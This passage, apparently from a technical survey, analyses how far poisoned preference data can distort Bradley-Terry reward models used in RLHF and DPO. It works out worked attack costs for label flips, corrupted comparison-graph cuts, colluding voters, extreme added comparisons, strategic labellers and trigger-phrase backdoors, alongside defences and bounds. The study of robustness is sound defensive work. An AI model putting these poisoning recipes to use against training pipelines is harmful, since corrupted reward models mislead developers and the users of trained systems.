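The full argument must allow for an adversary who sees the data before choosing which labels to flip. For a set of εn flips and a direction u fixed in advance, the average (1/n) Σ_F s(u·x) is typically about √(ε/n) in size when u·x has a root-mean-square of 1. The adversary can choose among roughly e^(εn·log(1/ε)) sets, and the largest of N light-tailed quantities is about √(log N) times a typical one. The largest average is therefore about √(ε/n) · √(εn·log(1/ε)) = ε√(log(1/ε)). Letting the adversary also choose the direction adds a term of order √(εd/n), which is negligible once n is well above d/(ε·log(1/ε)).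 For 100 features and 1% flips, this threshold is about 2,200 comparisons.

The limit from the normal calculation can fail when u·x does not have light tails, as in the helpfulness and caution data. Along the caution direction, u·x is zero for 99% of comparisons and ten times its root-mean-square for the rest. With 25 flips in 10,000 comparisons, the normal calculation would limit D to about 0.04, but the attack reaches 0.11.

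Ordinary maximum likelihood gets this near-linear rate without discarding any data, because a flip never contributes more than its own x. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) instead defines an estimate that keeps only the (1 − ε)n observations it fits best, and approximates it by alternating between choosing the observations and refitting the model. Mandal and colleagues build on this method to handle an adversary who also rewrites features. When the data cover every direction, they obtain an error of order ε·e^√log(1/ε), times a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the features. At ε = 1%, e^√log(1/ε) is 8.6 and √log(1/ε) is 2.1, so the stronger adversary worsens the dependence on ε only modestly.

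### Why the curvature must hold along the whole path

In the exact equation, cᵢ is the curvature averaged over every margin between the clean fit and the attacked one. The usual first-order approximation uses the curvature at the clean estimate instead, which can be badly wrong. For example, a single pair with a margin of 3 has a curvature of 0.045. If the adversary flips 4% of the votes from B to A, the approximation gives a rise of 0.04/0.045 = 0.89. The actual rise is 1.90, because the curve flattens as the margin grows. Flipping 5% makes the fitted margin infinite.

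The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens in both directions, so the curvature of the loss over any interval is smallest at one of the endpoints. Checking the margins at the clean and attacked estimates is therefore enough. A developer who suspects an attack can compute the margins of the attacked fit but not those of the clean one, so a guarantee needs another way to bound both.

One way is to cap the margins. If the developer only considers weights that keep every margin in the data between −B and B, both estimates obey the cap and c is at least the curvature at B. Zhu and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector and assume a limit on the length of the features, so no margin can exceed twice the product of the two limits. When the cap binds, the first-order condition becomes an inequality. Multiplied by v, it still gives

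(1/n) Σ cᵢ (v·x)² ≤ (1/n) Σ_F s (v·x),

which is all that the bounds need.

Bong and Rinaldo object that analysts seldom know a valid cap in advance. For honest data in models with one score per item, they need no cap on the fitted scores. They measure error with a function that grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones, matching how the likelihood flattens. Their bound depends on the likelihood's curvature at the true scores.

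The developer can also penalize large weights. Adding (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss for each comparison changes the Euclidean bound to ε·max‖x‖/(μ + c·λmin), which is finite even when c or λmin is zero. Yang and colleagues write the loss as a sum over comparisons plus a penalty with a fixed strength, so in their notation that strength would have to rise in proportion to n to keep the same protection.

Penalties also distort the fit to honest data. On a single pair with a true margin of 1, a penalty with μ = 0.1 lowers the fitted margin to 0.68 even without an attack. Flipping 5% of the votes to B then lowers it by a further 0.15, compared with 0.24 without the penalty. The penalty therefore introduces an error of 0.32 to reduce the effect of the attack by 0.09, which is not worthwhile unless the developer has other reasons to use it.

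For small attacks there is also a local argument that needs neither device. The logarithm of the curvature has slope 1 − 2p, which always lies between −1 and 1, so moving a margin by one unit can shrink its curvature by a factor of e at most. Let c₀ be the smallest curvature at the clean estimate and define

a = ε · (max‖x‖)² / (c₀ · λmin).

If we average the lowest curvature the path allows and substitute it into the Euclidean bound, we find that no margin in the data moves by more than −log(1 − a) when a is below 1. In the example with a margin of 3 and 4% flips, a is 0.89 and the limit is 2.17, reasonably close to the true shift of 1.90. But (max‖x‖)²/λmin is at least d, the number of features, so with 100 features the bound applies only when ε is below c₀/100. That is under 0.2% even when every margin is at most 1.

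The local argument also assumes that the clean estimate is finite. Bong and Rinaldo prove that for d items this assumption fails with probability at most 2/√d if the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the curvature matrix at the true scores is at least 2·log(d)/n.

### How the bounds grow with the margin

If margins can be as large as B, the smallest possible curvature is e^B/(1 + e^B)², and

1/c = e^B + 2 + e^(−B).

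All three bounds are proportional to 1/c, so for large B they grow as e^B. With a cap of B, no attack can change a predicted margin by more than 2B, so the bound on D is vacuous once √ε/c exceeds 2B.

| Cap B | 1/c | Bound on D at 1% flips | Greatest possible D | Bound is vacuous above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 2 | 15% flips |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 4 | 18% flips |
| 3 | 22 | 2.2 | 6 | 7.3% flips |
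| 5 | 150 | 15 | 10 | 0.44% flips |
| 8 | 2,983 | 298 | 16 | 0.003% flips |

The bound is useful for caps up to about 3 and nearly useless for caps of 5 or more. It is large at high caps partly because flips that exaggerate a wide margin can do real damage, making the fit infinite if nothing caps it. But the formula greatly overestimates the damage from flips that shrink a wide margin. For a single pair with a margin of 8 and 5% of the votes flipped to B, dividing ε by the smallest curvature gives a bound of 149, but the margin actually falls by about 5.

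Using the smallest curvature also makes the bound unnecessarily loose when the data mix close and one-sided comparisons. The derivation only requires (1/n) Σ cᵢ(v·x)² to be at least c times D² for every v, and a few very flat comparisons hardly affect that average. If the features are normally distributed and the margins have a standard deviation of 3, the widest margin among 10,000 comparisons will be about 11.7, with a curvature of 0.000008. But about a quarter of the comparisons have margins within one unit of zero, and the average in the worst direction is 0.028, more than 3,000 times the smallest curvature. For attacks small enough to leave the curvatures nearly unchanged, 0.028 can be used as c. At 0.1% flips, the normal-features bound is then 0.13, compared with more than 400 using the smallest curvature.

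Li and colleagues make a related distinction for items with individual scores. Their bounds on honest data contain e raised to the largest score gap between items that annotators compared, which can be much smaller than the largest gap between any two items. They square this exponential in their bound on the largest error in any one score, but not in their bound on the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true scores. The developer chooses which items to compare, and so has some control over the curvature.

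Suppose seven items have rewards spaced one unit apart, so the best and worst differ by 6. If annotators compare the best and worst directly, flipping 5% of the votes in favour of the worst lowers the fitted gap by 3.1. If the same number of annotators compare a chain of neighbouring items instead, flipping 5% of the votes on each of the six links lowers the total gap by 1.4. An adversary who wants to inflate the gap can make it infinite by flipping 0.25% of the votes in the direct comparison, but needs about 4.5% of all votes to do the same to one link of the chain. The chain's sampling error is also about a third smaller, although each link gets only a sixth of the votes.

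### What more comparisons change

None of the three bounds contains n directly. If the data set grows and the adversary flips a constant share of it, the bounds stay the same and only the sampling error falls.

For honest data, Zhu and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate lies within a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n) of the true weights in the data-weighted norm. They take the result from earlier work on bandits and reinforcement learning. The exact equation shows where the curvature enters. Replace the flipped sum with the honest noise, Σ(y − p)x, where p is the true probability of a vote for A. Each vote has a variance of at most 1/4, and the noise spreads over d directions, so by the same steps the root-mean-square sampling error is at most

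√(d/n) / (2c).

The attacked estimate differs from the true weights by at most this plus the corruption bound. Both have c in the denominator, so it cancels when we compare them. With 100 features and 1% flips, and everything still to be divided by c, the terms are:

| Comparisons | Sampling error | Corruption, any features | Corruption, normal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.158 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
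| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.029 |

The corruption term overtakes the sampling error at 2,500 comparisons for arbitrary features and at about 30,000 for normal ones. Dropping the constants and comparing only the rates, as theoretical papers usually do, moves these crossovers to d/ε = 10,000 and d/(ε²·log(1/ε)) ≈ 217,000. With or without the constants, the crossover comes much later for light-tailed features, because they give the adversary fewer extreme comparisons to flip.

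The crossover between the actual errors depends on the margin, even though c cancels in the crossover between the two bounds. If every comparison has curvature c, the honest votes also have variance c, and the sampling error is about √(d/(cn)). As margins widen, this error grows more slowly than the bound of √(d/n)/(2c), so the corruption term exceeds it sooner, as it did for a single pair.

Mandal and colleagues' bound for their trimmed fit has the same two-part structure. It limits the loss in average log-likelihood to the sum of a term proportional to ε and a term proportional to d/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of comparisons. Only the d/N term shrinks with more data. For their near-linear guarantee, they assume that N is at least of order d/ε², so that the corruption term dominates.

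The conclusion changes if the adversary can flip a fixed number of labels, K, instead of a fixed share. Then ε = K/n, and the general bound becomes √(K/n)/c, which shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error. The bound and the sampling error are equal when K = d/4, whatever the size of the data set. If the adversary can flip at most 25 labels, a developer with 100 features can keep improving the reward model by collecting data. This is a reason to limit how many labels any one account can submit, because new honest annotators then dilute the attack.

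### How many flips an attack needs

A developer may want to turn the question around and ask how many flips it would take to produce a particular bad reward model. Call the weights of that model the target. The first-order condition holds at the target only if the flips satisfy

Σ_F s x = g, with g = Σ (σ(target·x) − y) x.

Here g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target, and anyone with the clean data can compute it. Each flip supplies a vector no longer than max‖x‖, so the adversary needs at least

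K ≥ ‖g‖ / max‖x‖

flips. Yang and colleagues prove this for DPO, where feature vectors have length at most 1 and the bound is ‖g‖/(2β), with β the strength of DPO's pull towards the reference model. If the adversary will settle for a near miss, in which the flips match g to within some distance ρ, then ρ comes off ‖g‖ in the numerator. The fitted weights are then within ρ/m of the target, where m is the least curvature of the whole loss, penalty included.

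This is the Euclidean bound in reverse, but it is sharper because g accounts for the exact curvature of the path instead of using a worst-case c. With 1,000 votes on a single pair, it gives the correct number of flips. Lowering the margin from 1 to 0 takes 231 flips, and lowering it from 3 to 1 takes about 222. Raising it from 3 to 5 takes about 41, and going on to 7 takes 6 more.

With many features, the flipped vectors may point in different directions and partly cancel, in which case the adversary needs more flips than the formula gives. Yang and colleagues provide two further conditions, each of which certifies that no set of K flips reaches the target. One applies the idea behind the √ε bound. If λmax is the largest eigenvalue of M, no K flips suffice when

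‖g‖ > √(K · n · λmax).

The other uses the coherence μ of the data, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two feature differences. No K flips suffice when

‖g‖² > (max‖x‖)² · (K + μK(K − 1)).

If all feature differences are perpendicular, μ is zero and the adversary needs at least ‖g‖² flips, in units where max‖x‖ is 1. If two of them are parallel, μ is 1 and the condition reduces to the simple count.

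Real data lie between these cases. Yang and colleagues measured a coherence of 0.81 in a random subset of 401 comparisons from the Stanford data and 0.26 in a subset they had selected for diversity. For a target with ‖g‖ = 10 in the same units, the simple count rules out attacks with up to 9 flips. The coherence condition rules out up to 11 flips at a coherence of 0.81 and up to 18 at 0.26, and would rule out up to 99 if all comparisons were perpendicular to each other. Coherence depends only on the most similar pair of comparisons, so one duplicated comparison raises it to 1 and removes the benefit.

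The eigenvalue condition is less sensitive to a single duplicate, but it gives a loose bound when most comparisons point the same way. For the 1,000 votes on one pair, we can use it to prove only that 53 flips are not enough, although the adversary needs 231.

Passing any one of these tests proves that no attack can reach that target with that number of flips, but failing them all doesn't prove that an attack exists. The adversary can use each comparison only once and only in the direction its label allows, so many targets are unreachable however many labels are flipped. Deciding whether a given target is reachable is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

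A developer usually cares less about one exact set of weights than about a decision, such as whether the model still ranks a safe answer above a dangerous one. Many targets reverse that order, and a certificate for one of them doesn't cover the rest. The bound on D covers them all at once. If the clean model separates the two answers by a margin m and their feature difference is z, reversing them takes at least

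K ≥ n c² m² / (zᵀM⁻¹z)

flips. With 10,000 comparisons, 100 features, a margin of 1, a typical z and c = 0.197, that guarantees only that the adversary needs 4. If the features are close to normal, the light-tailed version raises the figure to about 65.

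## Limits when the adversary chooses where the corruption falls

The flip bounds in the previous section describe the adversary only by ε, the share of all comparisons it corrupts. But where the corrupted comparisons fall can matter more than how many there are. This is easiest to see with a fixed set of items, such as chatbots in an arena, where each item has its own score.

### Cuts in a graph of items

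The comparisons form a graph in which each item is a point and an edge joins any two items that annotators compared. Each edge is labelled with the share of votes that each of its two items won. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) consider an adversary who knows the true scores and can add edges, delete them or change their labels. They ask whether anyone could recover the true scores from the resulting graph, even with unlimited votes on every honest edge.

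A cut divides the items into two groups, and a comparison crosses the cut if it involves one item from each group. The data determine the true scores if and only if honest comparisons outnumber corrupted ones across every cut.

The example has five items and seven edges. The true strengths (e raised to the reward) are 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, each divided by 70. The adversary wants to promote items 1 and 2, and changes only the votes on the three edges between them and the other items. Item 1's share of the votes rises from 1/3 to 7/11 against each of items 3 and 4, and item 2's share against item 4 rises from 1/2 to 7/9.

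| Item | True strength × 70 | True rank | Strength × 70 after the attack | Rank after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 (tied) | 28 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 4 (tied) |
| 4 | 14 | 2 (tied) | 8 | 4 (tied) |
| 5 | 21 | 1 | 12 | 3 |

The attack raises the rewards of items 1 and 2 by log 3.5, or 1.25, relative to the rest. The false strengths fit all seven edges perfectly, including the four the adversary left alone, because those four connect items within the same group. The maximum-likelihood fit therefore returns the false strengths exactly, and no goodness-of-fit test can detect the attack.

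An honest majority across every cut is enough to identify the true rewards. Any rival set of rewards defines a cut between the items it overrates the most, relative to the true rewards, and all the others. Every edge across this cut has a different margin under the rival rewards than under the true ones, so no honest edge fits the rival. If honest edges outnumber corrupted ones, the rival therefore fits fewer than half the edges on that cut, whereas the true rewards fit more than half on every cut. Conversely, if corrupted edges make up half or more of some cut, the adversary can make them all consistent with a constant shift of one side, and nobody can tell which set of edges is honest.

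Maximum likelihood is less robust than this condition suggests. It averages the crossing edges instead of taking a majority vote, so even a corrupted minority shifts the estimate.

Suppose there are two groups of 50 items, and every item in the first group has a true score 1 higher than every item in the second. Annotators compare every pair within each group, for 2,450 edges, and compare each item with one counterpart in the other group, for 50 more. An adversary who corrupts 25 of the 50 edges between the groups controls only 1% of all edges and at most one of the 50 edges at any item, but honest edges are no longer a majority of those between the groups. If the adversary makes the worse item win unanimously on those 25 edges, and each edge has the same number of votes, the maximum-likelihood fit puts the first group about 0.55 below the second on average. More generally, Agarwal and colleagues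 describe how an adversary limited to a fraction of order 1/n of the edges at each of n items can still make the scores unrecoverable when few edges connect two dense groups.

More data within the groups would reduce the corrupted share of comparisons without weakening this attack. Doubling the votes on every within-group pair, for example, would halve that share to about 0.5%, but the two groups would still swap places in the ranking.

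Random comparisons are much safer. In an Erdős-Rényi graph, each pair of items has the same independent chance of being joined by an edge. Agarwal and colleagues show that, if such a graph has enough edges, the true scores are recoverable when the adversary corrupts less than a quarter of the edges at every item. They also show that some attack succeeds if the adversary may corrupt more than a quarter. The threshold is a quarter because, when the items are split into equal halves, about half of each item's edges cross between the halves. An adversary who corrupts a quarter of every item's edges, choosing only ones that cross, therefore controls half of the crossing edges. If one group is smaller, a larger share of its items' edges cross, so the adversary has to corrupt a larger share of them.

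The limit on corruption has to apply to each item separately. Otherwise, the adversary could make one item's score unrecoverable by corrupting half of that item's edges, which is only about 1/n of all the edges in the graph. With 100 items, corrupting 1% of the edges is enough.

Even when the scores are recoverable in principle, they are hard to recover in practice, because 50 items give more than 500 trillion cuts to check. Agarwal and colleagues look for inconsistent cycles instead. Margins around a cycle of uncorrupted edges add up to zero, so a cycle whose margins don't must contain a corrupted edge. Their algorithm solves a linear program that assigns suspicion to the edges on such cycles, deletes the most suspicious, and fits the rest. They prove that it works when the corrupted fraction at each item is at most log(np)/(125 log n), where p is the chance that a given pair is an edge.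 This limit is never more than 0.8%, far below a quarter. Within it, more votes per pair reduce the error at the same rate as without an adversary, up to constants.

In simulations with 50 items and about eight edges per item, the algorithm did better than the proof guarantees. As the corruption per item rose from 5% to 25%, the errors of two standard methods, including maximum likelihood, grew steadily, while the pruned fit's error stayed flat until the rate became high. But in two public data sets of real comparisons, one of GIFs and one of YouTube videos, Agarwal and colleagues found cuts where a single corrupted edge broke the majority condition, so they ran their real-data experiments on data sets with complete rankings.

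Reward model data are even more vulnerable. If each response appears in only one comparison, every edge in the comparison graph is a cut by itself, and one corrupted vote determines the gap between the two responses it compares. Other comparisons can provide evidence against that vote only through features that the responses share.

### Colluding voters

An adversary who controls voters rather than pairs has a share of the votes on every edge. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine study this case in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*. They call the controlled voters Byzantine, a distributed computing term for participants who may behave arbitrarily. The adversary knows the true strengths, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm, and can coordinate its voters freely.

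Datar and colleagues first attack Rank Centrality, a popular alternative to maximum likelihood. It simulates a random walk that tends to move from losing items to winning ones, and scores each item by how often the walk visits it. They prove that if the Byzantine voters choose the weaker item in every pair, then for some true strengths the error stays above an amount proportional to the Byzantine share, however many votes each pair receives. In simulations with 200 items and 100 votes per pair, this strategy brought the correlation between the estimated and true rankings close to zero when about 30% of voters were Byzantine.

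The single-pair formula roughly predicts that figure. Strengths in the simulation were uniform between 1 and 100, so about half of all pairs were within a factor of two in strength. An adversary needs 25% of the voters to reverse the majority on all of those pairs, and a ranking with half of its pairs reversed has a correlation of zero.

Datar and colleagues' remedy requires each voter to answer several questions. For each item, a random panel of voters compares it with all its neighbours in the graph. The algorithm then totals each voter's answers under every combination of plus and minus signs. Whenever too many voters' totals lie far from the panel's median, it removes those voters. This works in theory for any Byzantine share below one half. At one half or above, no algorithm can work, because the Byzantine voters can vote as honest people would if a different set of scores were true.

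This threshold is higher than the one-quarter threshold for corrupted edges because the algorithm assigns voters to pairs at random, which gives colluders about the same share of the votes across every cut. Treating every edge with a Byzantine vote as corrupted would be far too pessimistic, because with 5% Byzantine voters and 10 votes per pair, about 40% of edges contain at least one such vote.

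However, the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For the faster version of the algorithm, the bound on the relative error is at least 480 times √(log log n / log n), which is over 200 for a million items. Datar and colleagues calculate that, with the thresholds from the proof, the filter would start removing voters only at around 10²¹ items. They loosened the thresholds for their experiments, where the filter roughly halved the error when the adversarial voters all followed one arbitrary ranking.

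### Uneven comparisons with honest votes

Two papers from 2026 consider uneven comparison graphs in which every vote is honest. They show how much the choice of pairs matters by itself, but they don't establish a limit on the effect of false votes.

Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, start from a graph in which every pair has at least a minimum chance of being compared. Their "semi-random" adversary may raise that chance for any pairs. A developer who adds new items halfway through data collection produces the same pattern without meaning to, because the old pairs end up overrepresented. The extra data is honest, but it can still make Rank Centrality less accurate. The algorithm divides every transition probability in its random walk by the largest number of neighbours that any item has, so extra comparisons inside one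 cluster slow the walk everywhere else, including between clusters. Lee and colleagues show that giving the edges suitable weights restores the usual accuracy if the graph is dense enough.

Maximum likelihood is less vulnerable to this. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds its error for any fixed graph by treating comparisons as electrical resistors. One comparison between two items gives a resistance of 1, a chain of two comparisons through a third item gives 2, and two comparisons of the same pair give 1/2. Up to constants, the error in the gap between two items is at most the square root of their resistance times log n, plus a term that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. Adding a comparison never raises a resistance or makes the graph less connected by the paper's measure, so extra honest data cannot worsen the bound. But extra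 data in one place may not improve the bound elsewhere. More votes within each group of 50 items, for example, still leave only 50 links between the two groups.

### When the adversary writes the responses

An adversary who writes its own comparisons chooses how hard each one pushes as well as in which direction.

Write each added comparison so that A is the winner, with feature difference x. At weights w, it contributes x/(1 + e^(w·x)) to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Taking the dot product with w shows whether it pushes the weights outwards, making them larger, or inwards, towards zero. If t = w·x is the margin that the model predicts for the winner, the push is

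t / (1 + e^t).

When the label agrees with the model's prediction, t is positive and the comparison pushes outwards, but only weakly. The push peaks at 0.278, when t is 1.28, and then fades because an outcome the model predicts with high confidence barely changes it. At t = 5 the push is only 0.03. When the label contradicts the prediction, t is negative and the comparison pulls inwards with a strength of almost |t|. A label that contradicts the model by a margin of 100 pulls inwards about 360 times as hard as any agreeing label can push outwards.

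Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that adding outliers to a logistic regression cannot make finite coefficients infinite. The original observations remain in the data and contradict any extreme fit. For a single pair with 953 votes for A and 47 for B, adding 1,000 votes for A raises the fitted margin only from 3.0 to 3.7, whereas flipping the 47 votes for B makes it infinite.

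Croux and colleagues proved that an adversary can bring all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero by adding two outliers per explanatory variable, whatever the size of the original sample.

The argument carries over to a reward model with d features. For each feature, the adversary adds two comparisons of a pair that differs by a large amount A in that feature alone, with opposite winners. Whatever the weight θᵢ on the feature, at least one of the two results surprises the model, and together they add at least A|θᵢ| to its loss. Setting all weights to zero would cost just log 2 per comparison, so the best fit must satisfy

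|θᵢ| ≤ (n + 2d) log 2 / A.

With 10,000 honest comparisons and 100 features, 200 added comparisons make up 2% of the data. By this formula, A must be about 700,000 to bring every weight below 0.01, so the attack needs features of unlimited size. Many language models rescale the input to their last layer to a roughly fixed length. A developer who uses such features, or caps their length, rules out comparisons this extreme. The longest allowed feature difference then limits how hard each added comparison can pull on the weights.

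Croux and colleagues demonstrated the collapse on a medical data set with 39 observations and two explanatory variables, whose slopes were 5.2 and 4.6. Adding one point with extreme values and the wrong label pulled both slopes towards zero, and classification accuracy fell almost to 50%. An equally extreme point with the right label had hardly any effect. They also note that standard errors grow when coefficients explode but not when they collapse, so a collapse is harder to notice from the usual output.

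The lasso, a common penalty that sets small coefficients to exactly zero, can worsen the damage from outliers. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2018) simulated one relevant variable among 999 irrelevant ones. With 5 or 10 outliers, the relevant coefficient shrank until it was hard to distinguish from the noise, so the lasso could drop it.

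Croux and colleagues' remedy gives zero weight to points far from the bulk of the data. In a simulation where mislabelled outliers added about 10% to the sample, the weighted fit stayed nearly unbiased. But in the drug-dose example, the 100 pairs about caution are the ones that look unusual, so a reward-model developer who used this remedy would delete all the honest evidence about caution.

It is also not enough for a method to resist collapse or explosion. Under the standard definition, an estimate breaks down when it goes to infinity. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) points out that a logistic fit that always returns zero is then perfectly robust, even though a reward model like that would give every response the same score.

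### How many added comparisons reach a target

An attacker usually wants to do more than cause a collapse. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many comparisons an attacker must add to make the trained system follow a policy of the attacker's choice. They assume the attacker can find a pair of responses with any feature difference it wants.

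As with flips, the added comparisons must cancel g, the gradient of the honest loss at the target weights w, which here includes any penalty. Taking the dot product with w turns this into a condition on the quantities t/(1 + e^t), which are at most 0.278 each. The attacker therefore needs at least

K ≥ w·g / 0.278

added comparisons. Nika and colleagues give this number, rounded up, as sufficient, using identical comparisons that all point along w. That construction cancels the honest gradient only if g also points along w, as it does when there are no honest data. Pointing the added comparisons along g instead gives the same count in general. If w·g is zero or negative, one comparison is enough.

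Suppose 1,000 honest annotators vote on pairs with a feature difference of 1, and A wins 731 times, so the fitted weight is 1. The next table shows how many comparisons an attacker must add to move the weight to each target.

| Target weight | Any feature difference allowed | Size of the difference used | Feature difference limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 109 | 175 |
| 0 | 1 | 462 | 462 |
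| −0.001 | 1 | about 700 | 463 |
| −0.1 | 92 | about 12 | 539 |
| −0.5 | 635 | about 2.5 | 937 |
| −1 | 1,660 | about 1.2 | 1,719 |

An attacker with no limit on feature length can erase the weight, or just barely reverse it, with a single comparison. Reversing it at its original size takes 1,660 comparisons, more than the number of honest votes. A weight of −0.001 may be enough for the attacker if the system only picks the highest-scoring response, but it would have almost no effect on reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. Limiting feature length removes most of the attacker's advantage for small targets but makes little difference for large ones.

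The gradient g is a sum over the honest comparisons, so collecting twice as many roughly doubles the cost of reaching a fixed target like −1. Nika and colleagues' general bounds grow in the same way. For systems that give a single response and trade reward against drift, they show that the attacker needs at most

(λ‖w‖² + 2n‖w‖) / 0.278

comparisons, rounded up, where n is the number of honest comparisons and λ is the strength of the penalty on the weights. In the example with a target of −1 and no penalty, this gives about 7,200, which is more than four times the exact count. Bounds of this kind tell an attacker what is sufficient. They don't promise the developer that a smaller attack will fail, which is what the lower bound on K does for a particular target.

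Without honest data, only the penalty limits the attacker, who needs λ‖w‖²/0.278 comparisons to reach a target w. When λ = 1, that is 4 comparisons for a target of length 1 and 33 for a target of length 3.

Nika and colleagues also analyse DPO and conclude that it resists attack better than RLHF when the target is far from the reference model. Their evidence is strongest when honest data are scarce, because their lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of honest comparisons from a quantity that depends on the penalty λ and the target's distance from the reference model. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 and almost no tolerance for missing the target, that quantity is 360, so the bound is vacuous once there are 360 honest comparisons. They acknowledge that the bound is informative only when the target is far away or honest data are few.

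### The corrupted share in each direction

The attacks on sparse cuts and those with extreme features succeed for the same reason. Each picks a direction u in feature space where the adversary has much more of the data than it has overall. We can measure its share there by

η(u) = Σ_adversary (u·x)² / Σ_all (u·x)²,

where the upper sum runs over the adversary's comparisons and the lower one over all comparisons. In a graph of items, a cut corresponds to the direction that raises every item on one side by the same amount. Only crossing edges have a component in that direction, so η is the corrupted share of the crossing comparisons.

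| Attack | Share of all comparisons | Share in the attacked direction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 corrupted links between two groups of 50 items | 1% | 50% |
| 100 comparisons about caution, added to 100 honest ones in a data set of 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| One comparison of length 462, added to 1,000 of length 1 | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| One comparison with a feature that no honest pair varies, added to 10,000 | 0.01% | 100% |

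This share also enters the bound on predicted margins. Let η be the largest share that the adversary has in any direction, and let c be the smallest curvature that the honest comparisons reach between the clean and attacked fits. Subtracting one first-order condition from the other, as for flipped labels, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the adversary's comparisons gives

D ≤ √(εη) / (c(1 − η)),

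where D is the root-mean-square change in margin over all comparisons, including the adversary's. This holds even if the adversary writes its own responses, as long as the clean estimate is finite.

If hostile annotators receive random pairs, η is close to ε and the bound is close to ε/c, which is 0.05 when they control 1% of comparisons and c = 0.197. If the same 1% makes up half of the data in some direction, the bound rises to 0.72, and if it makes up 90%, the bound is 4.8. At 100% the bound is infinite, because that direction contains no honest comparisons to counteract the attack.

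When a feature appears only in the adversary's comparisons, only a penalty on the weights limits the damage. Suppose that only the adversary's comparisons contain a certain phrase, that the phrase adds one feature of size 1, and that the response with the phrase always wins. With a penalty of λ = 1, one such comparison gives the phrase a weight of 0.40, ten give it 1.63, and a hundred give it 3.36. The amount of honest data on other subjects doesn't change these weights. Backdoor attacks on neural reward models, which plant a trigger phrase in the training data, also rely on the lack of honest comparisons containing the phrase.

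A developer can't calculate η without knowing who is hostile, but can calculate it separately for each account or each comparison. For a single comparison, η is its leverage, the largest share of the data it supplies in any direction. With d features and n comparisons, leverage averages d/n when the data cover every direction, so 100 features and 10,000 comparisons give an average of 1%. When there are fewer comparisons than features, many or all comparisons can have a leverage of 100%. Yang and colleagues attacked a subset of 401 Stanford comparisons with 768 features, in which every comparison that isn't a linear combination of the others is the only evidence about some direction.

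An annotator with a small share in every direction can still do harm if the others don't care about the outcome. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who misreport their preferences to get a policy they like better. They examine a method that fits a separate reward for each labeller, then seeks the policy with the highest average reward, estimated cautiously to allow for uncertainty. They prove that one strategic labeller can reduce the average reward across labellers almost to zero, even when some policy would bring it close to the maximum that the limits on weights and features allow. The labeller does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, including the labeller. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since the result assumes that each labeller has already supplied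 plenty.

Suppose there are ten labellers and no feature's weight can exceed 5. On average they prefer response P to response Q by 1, but Q has 3 more units of an irrelevant feature. One labeller votes as though that feature had a weight of 5. The feature's average weight becomes 0.5, which raises Q's score by 1.5 relative to P's and makes Q the winner.

Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the votes would limit the exaggeration. On pairs that differ by one unit of the irrelevant feature, nine honest labellers split evenly, so the tenth can raise the winning share to at most 55%. The fitted weight is then 0.20, Q gains 0.6, and P still wins. The pooled fit counts votes, so a labeller who claims to care enormously about the feature has little more influence than one who consistently votes for it.

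Kleine Buening and colleagues show that if a method always makes honesty a labeller's best strategy, it achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. As a compromise, they take the median of the labellers' fitted weights on each feature. In the example, nine of the weights are about zero and one is 5, so the median is about zero. Under an added assumption about which policies are available, a labeller can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by lying, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller and κ grows when a labeller's own comparisons leave some directions thinly covered. The median therefore needs good data from every labeller in every direction, whereas a pooled fit can learn about a rare subject from the few labellers who know it.

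## The error no estimator can avoid

Some of the damage described so far comes from maximum likelihood, but the rest would remain whatever method the developer used. Suppose a developer knows that 5% of annotators are hostile and sees A win 69.5% of a very large number of votes on one pair. The true margin could be 1.00, with every hostile annotator voting for B, or 0.75, with every hostile annotator voting for A. Both cases produce the same vote share, so any method returns the same answer in both and must be wrong by at least 0.13 in one of them.

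The same argument works for any two margins. If they give A winning probabilities p₁ and p₂, a fraction α of hostile annotators can make the votes look identical whenever p₁ and p₂ differ by at most α/(1 − α). The difference in margin is the difference in probability divided by the average curvature c between the two margins, and an estimator can do no better than land halfway. The unavoidable error is therefore

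α / (2(1 − α)c).

An adversary who flips chosen votes can move each share by ε, and so can make two cases whose shares differ by 2ε look the same. The unavoidable error is therefore ε/c. Collecting more votes doesn't reduce either figure, because the two cases look the same at every sample size.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, find that the smallest worst-case error in several estimation problems is, up to constants, the larger of two quantities: the best error achievable on clean data, and the greatest distance between two parameter values that contamination can make indistinguishable. For the mean of d normally distributed measurements, these are √(d/n) and ε. In the Bradley-Terry model, the second quantity is also divided by the curvature, which is why wide margins are hard to protect.

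### One pair, anonymous votes

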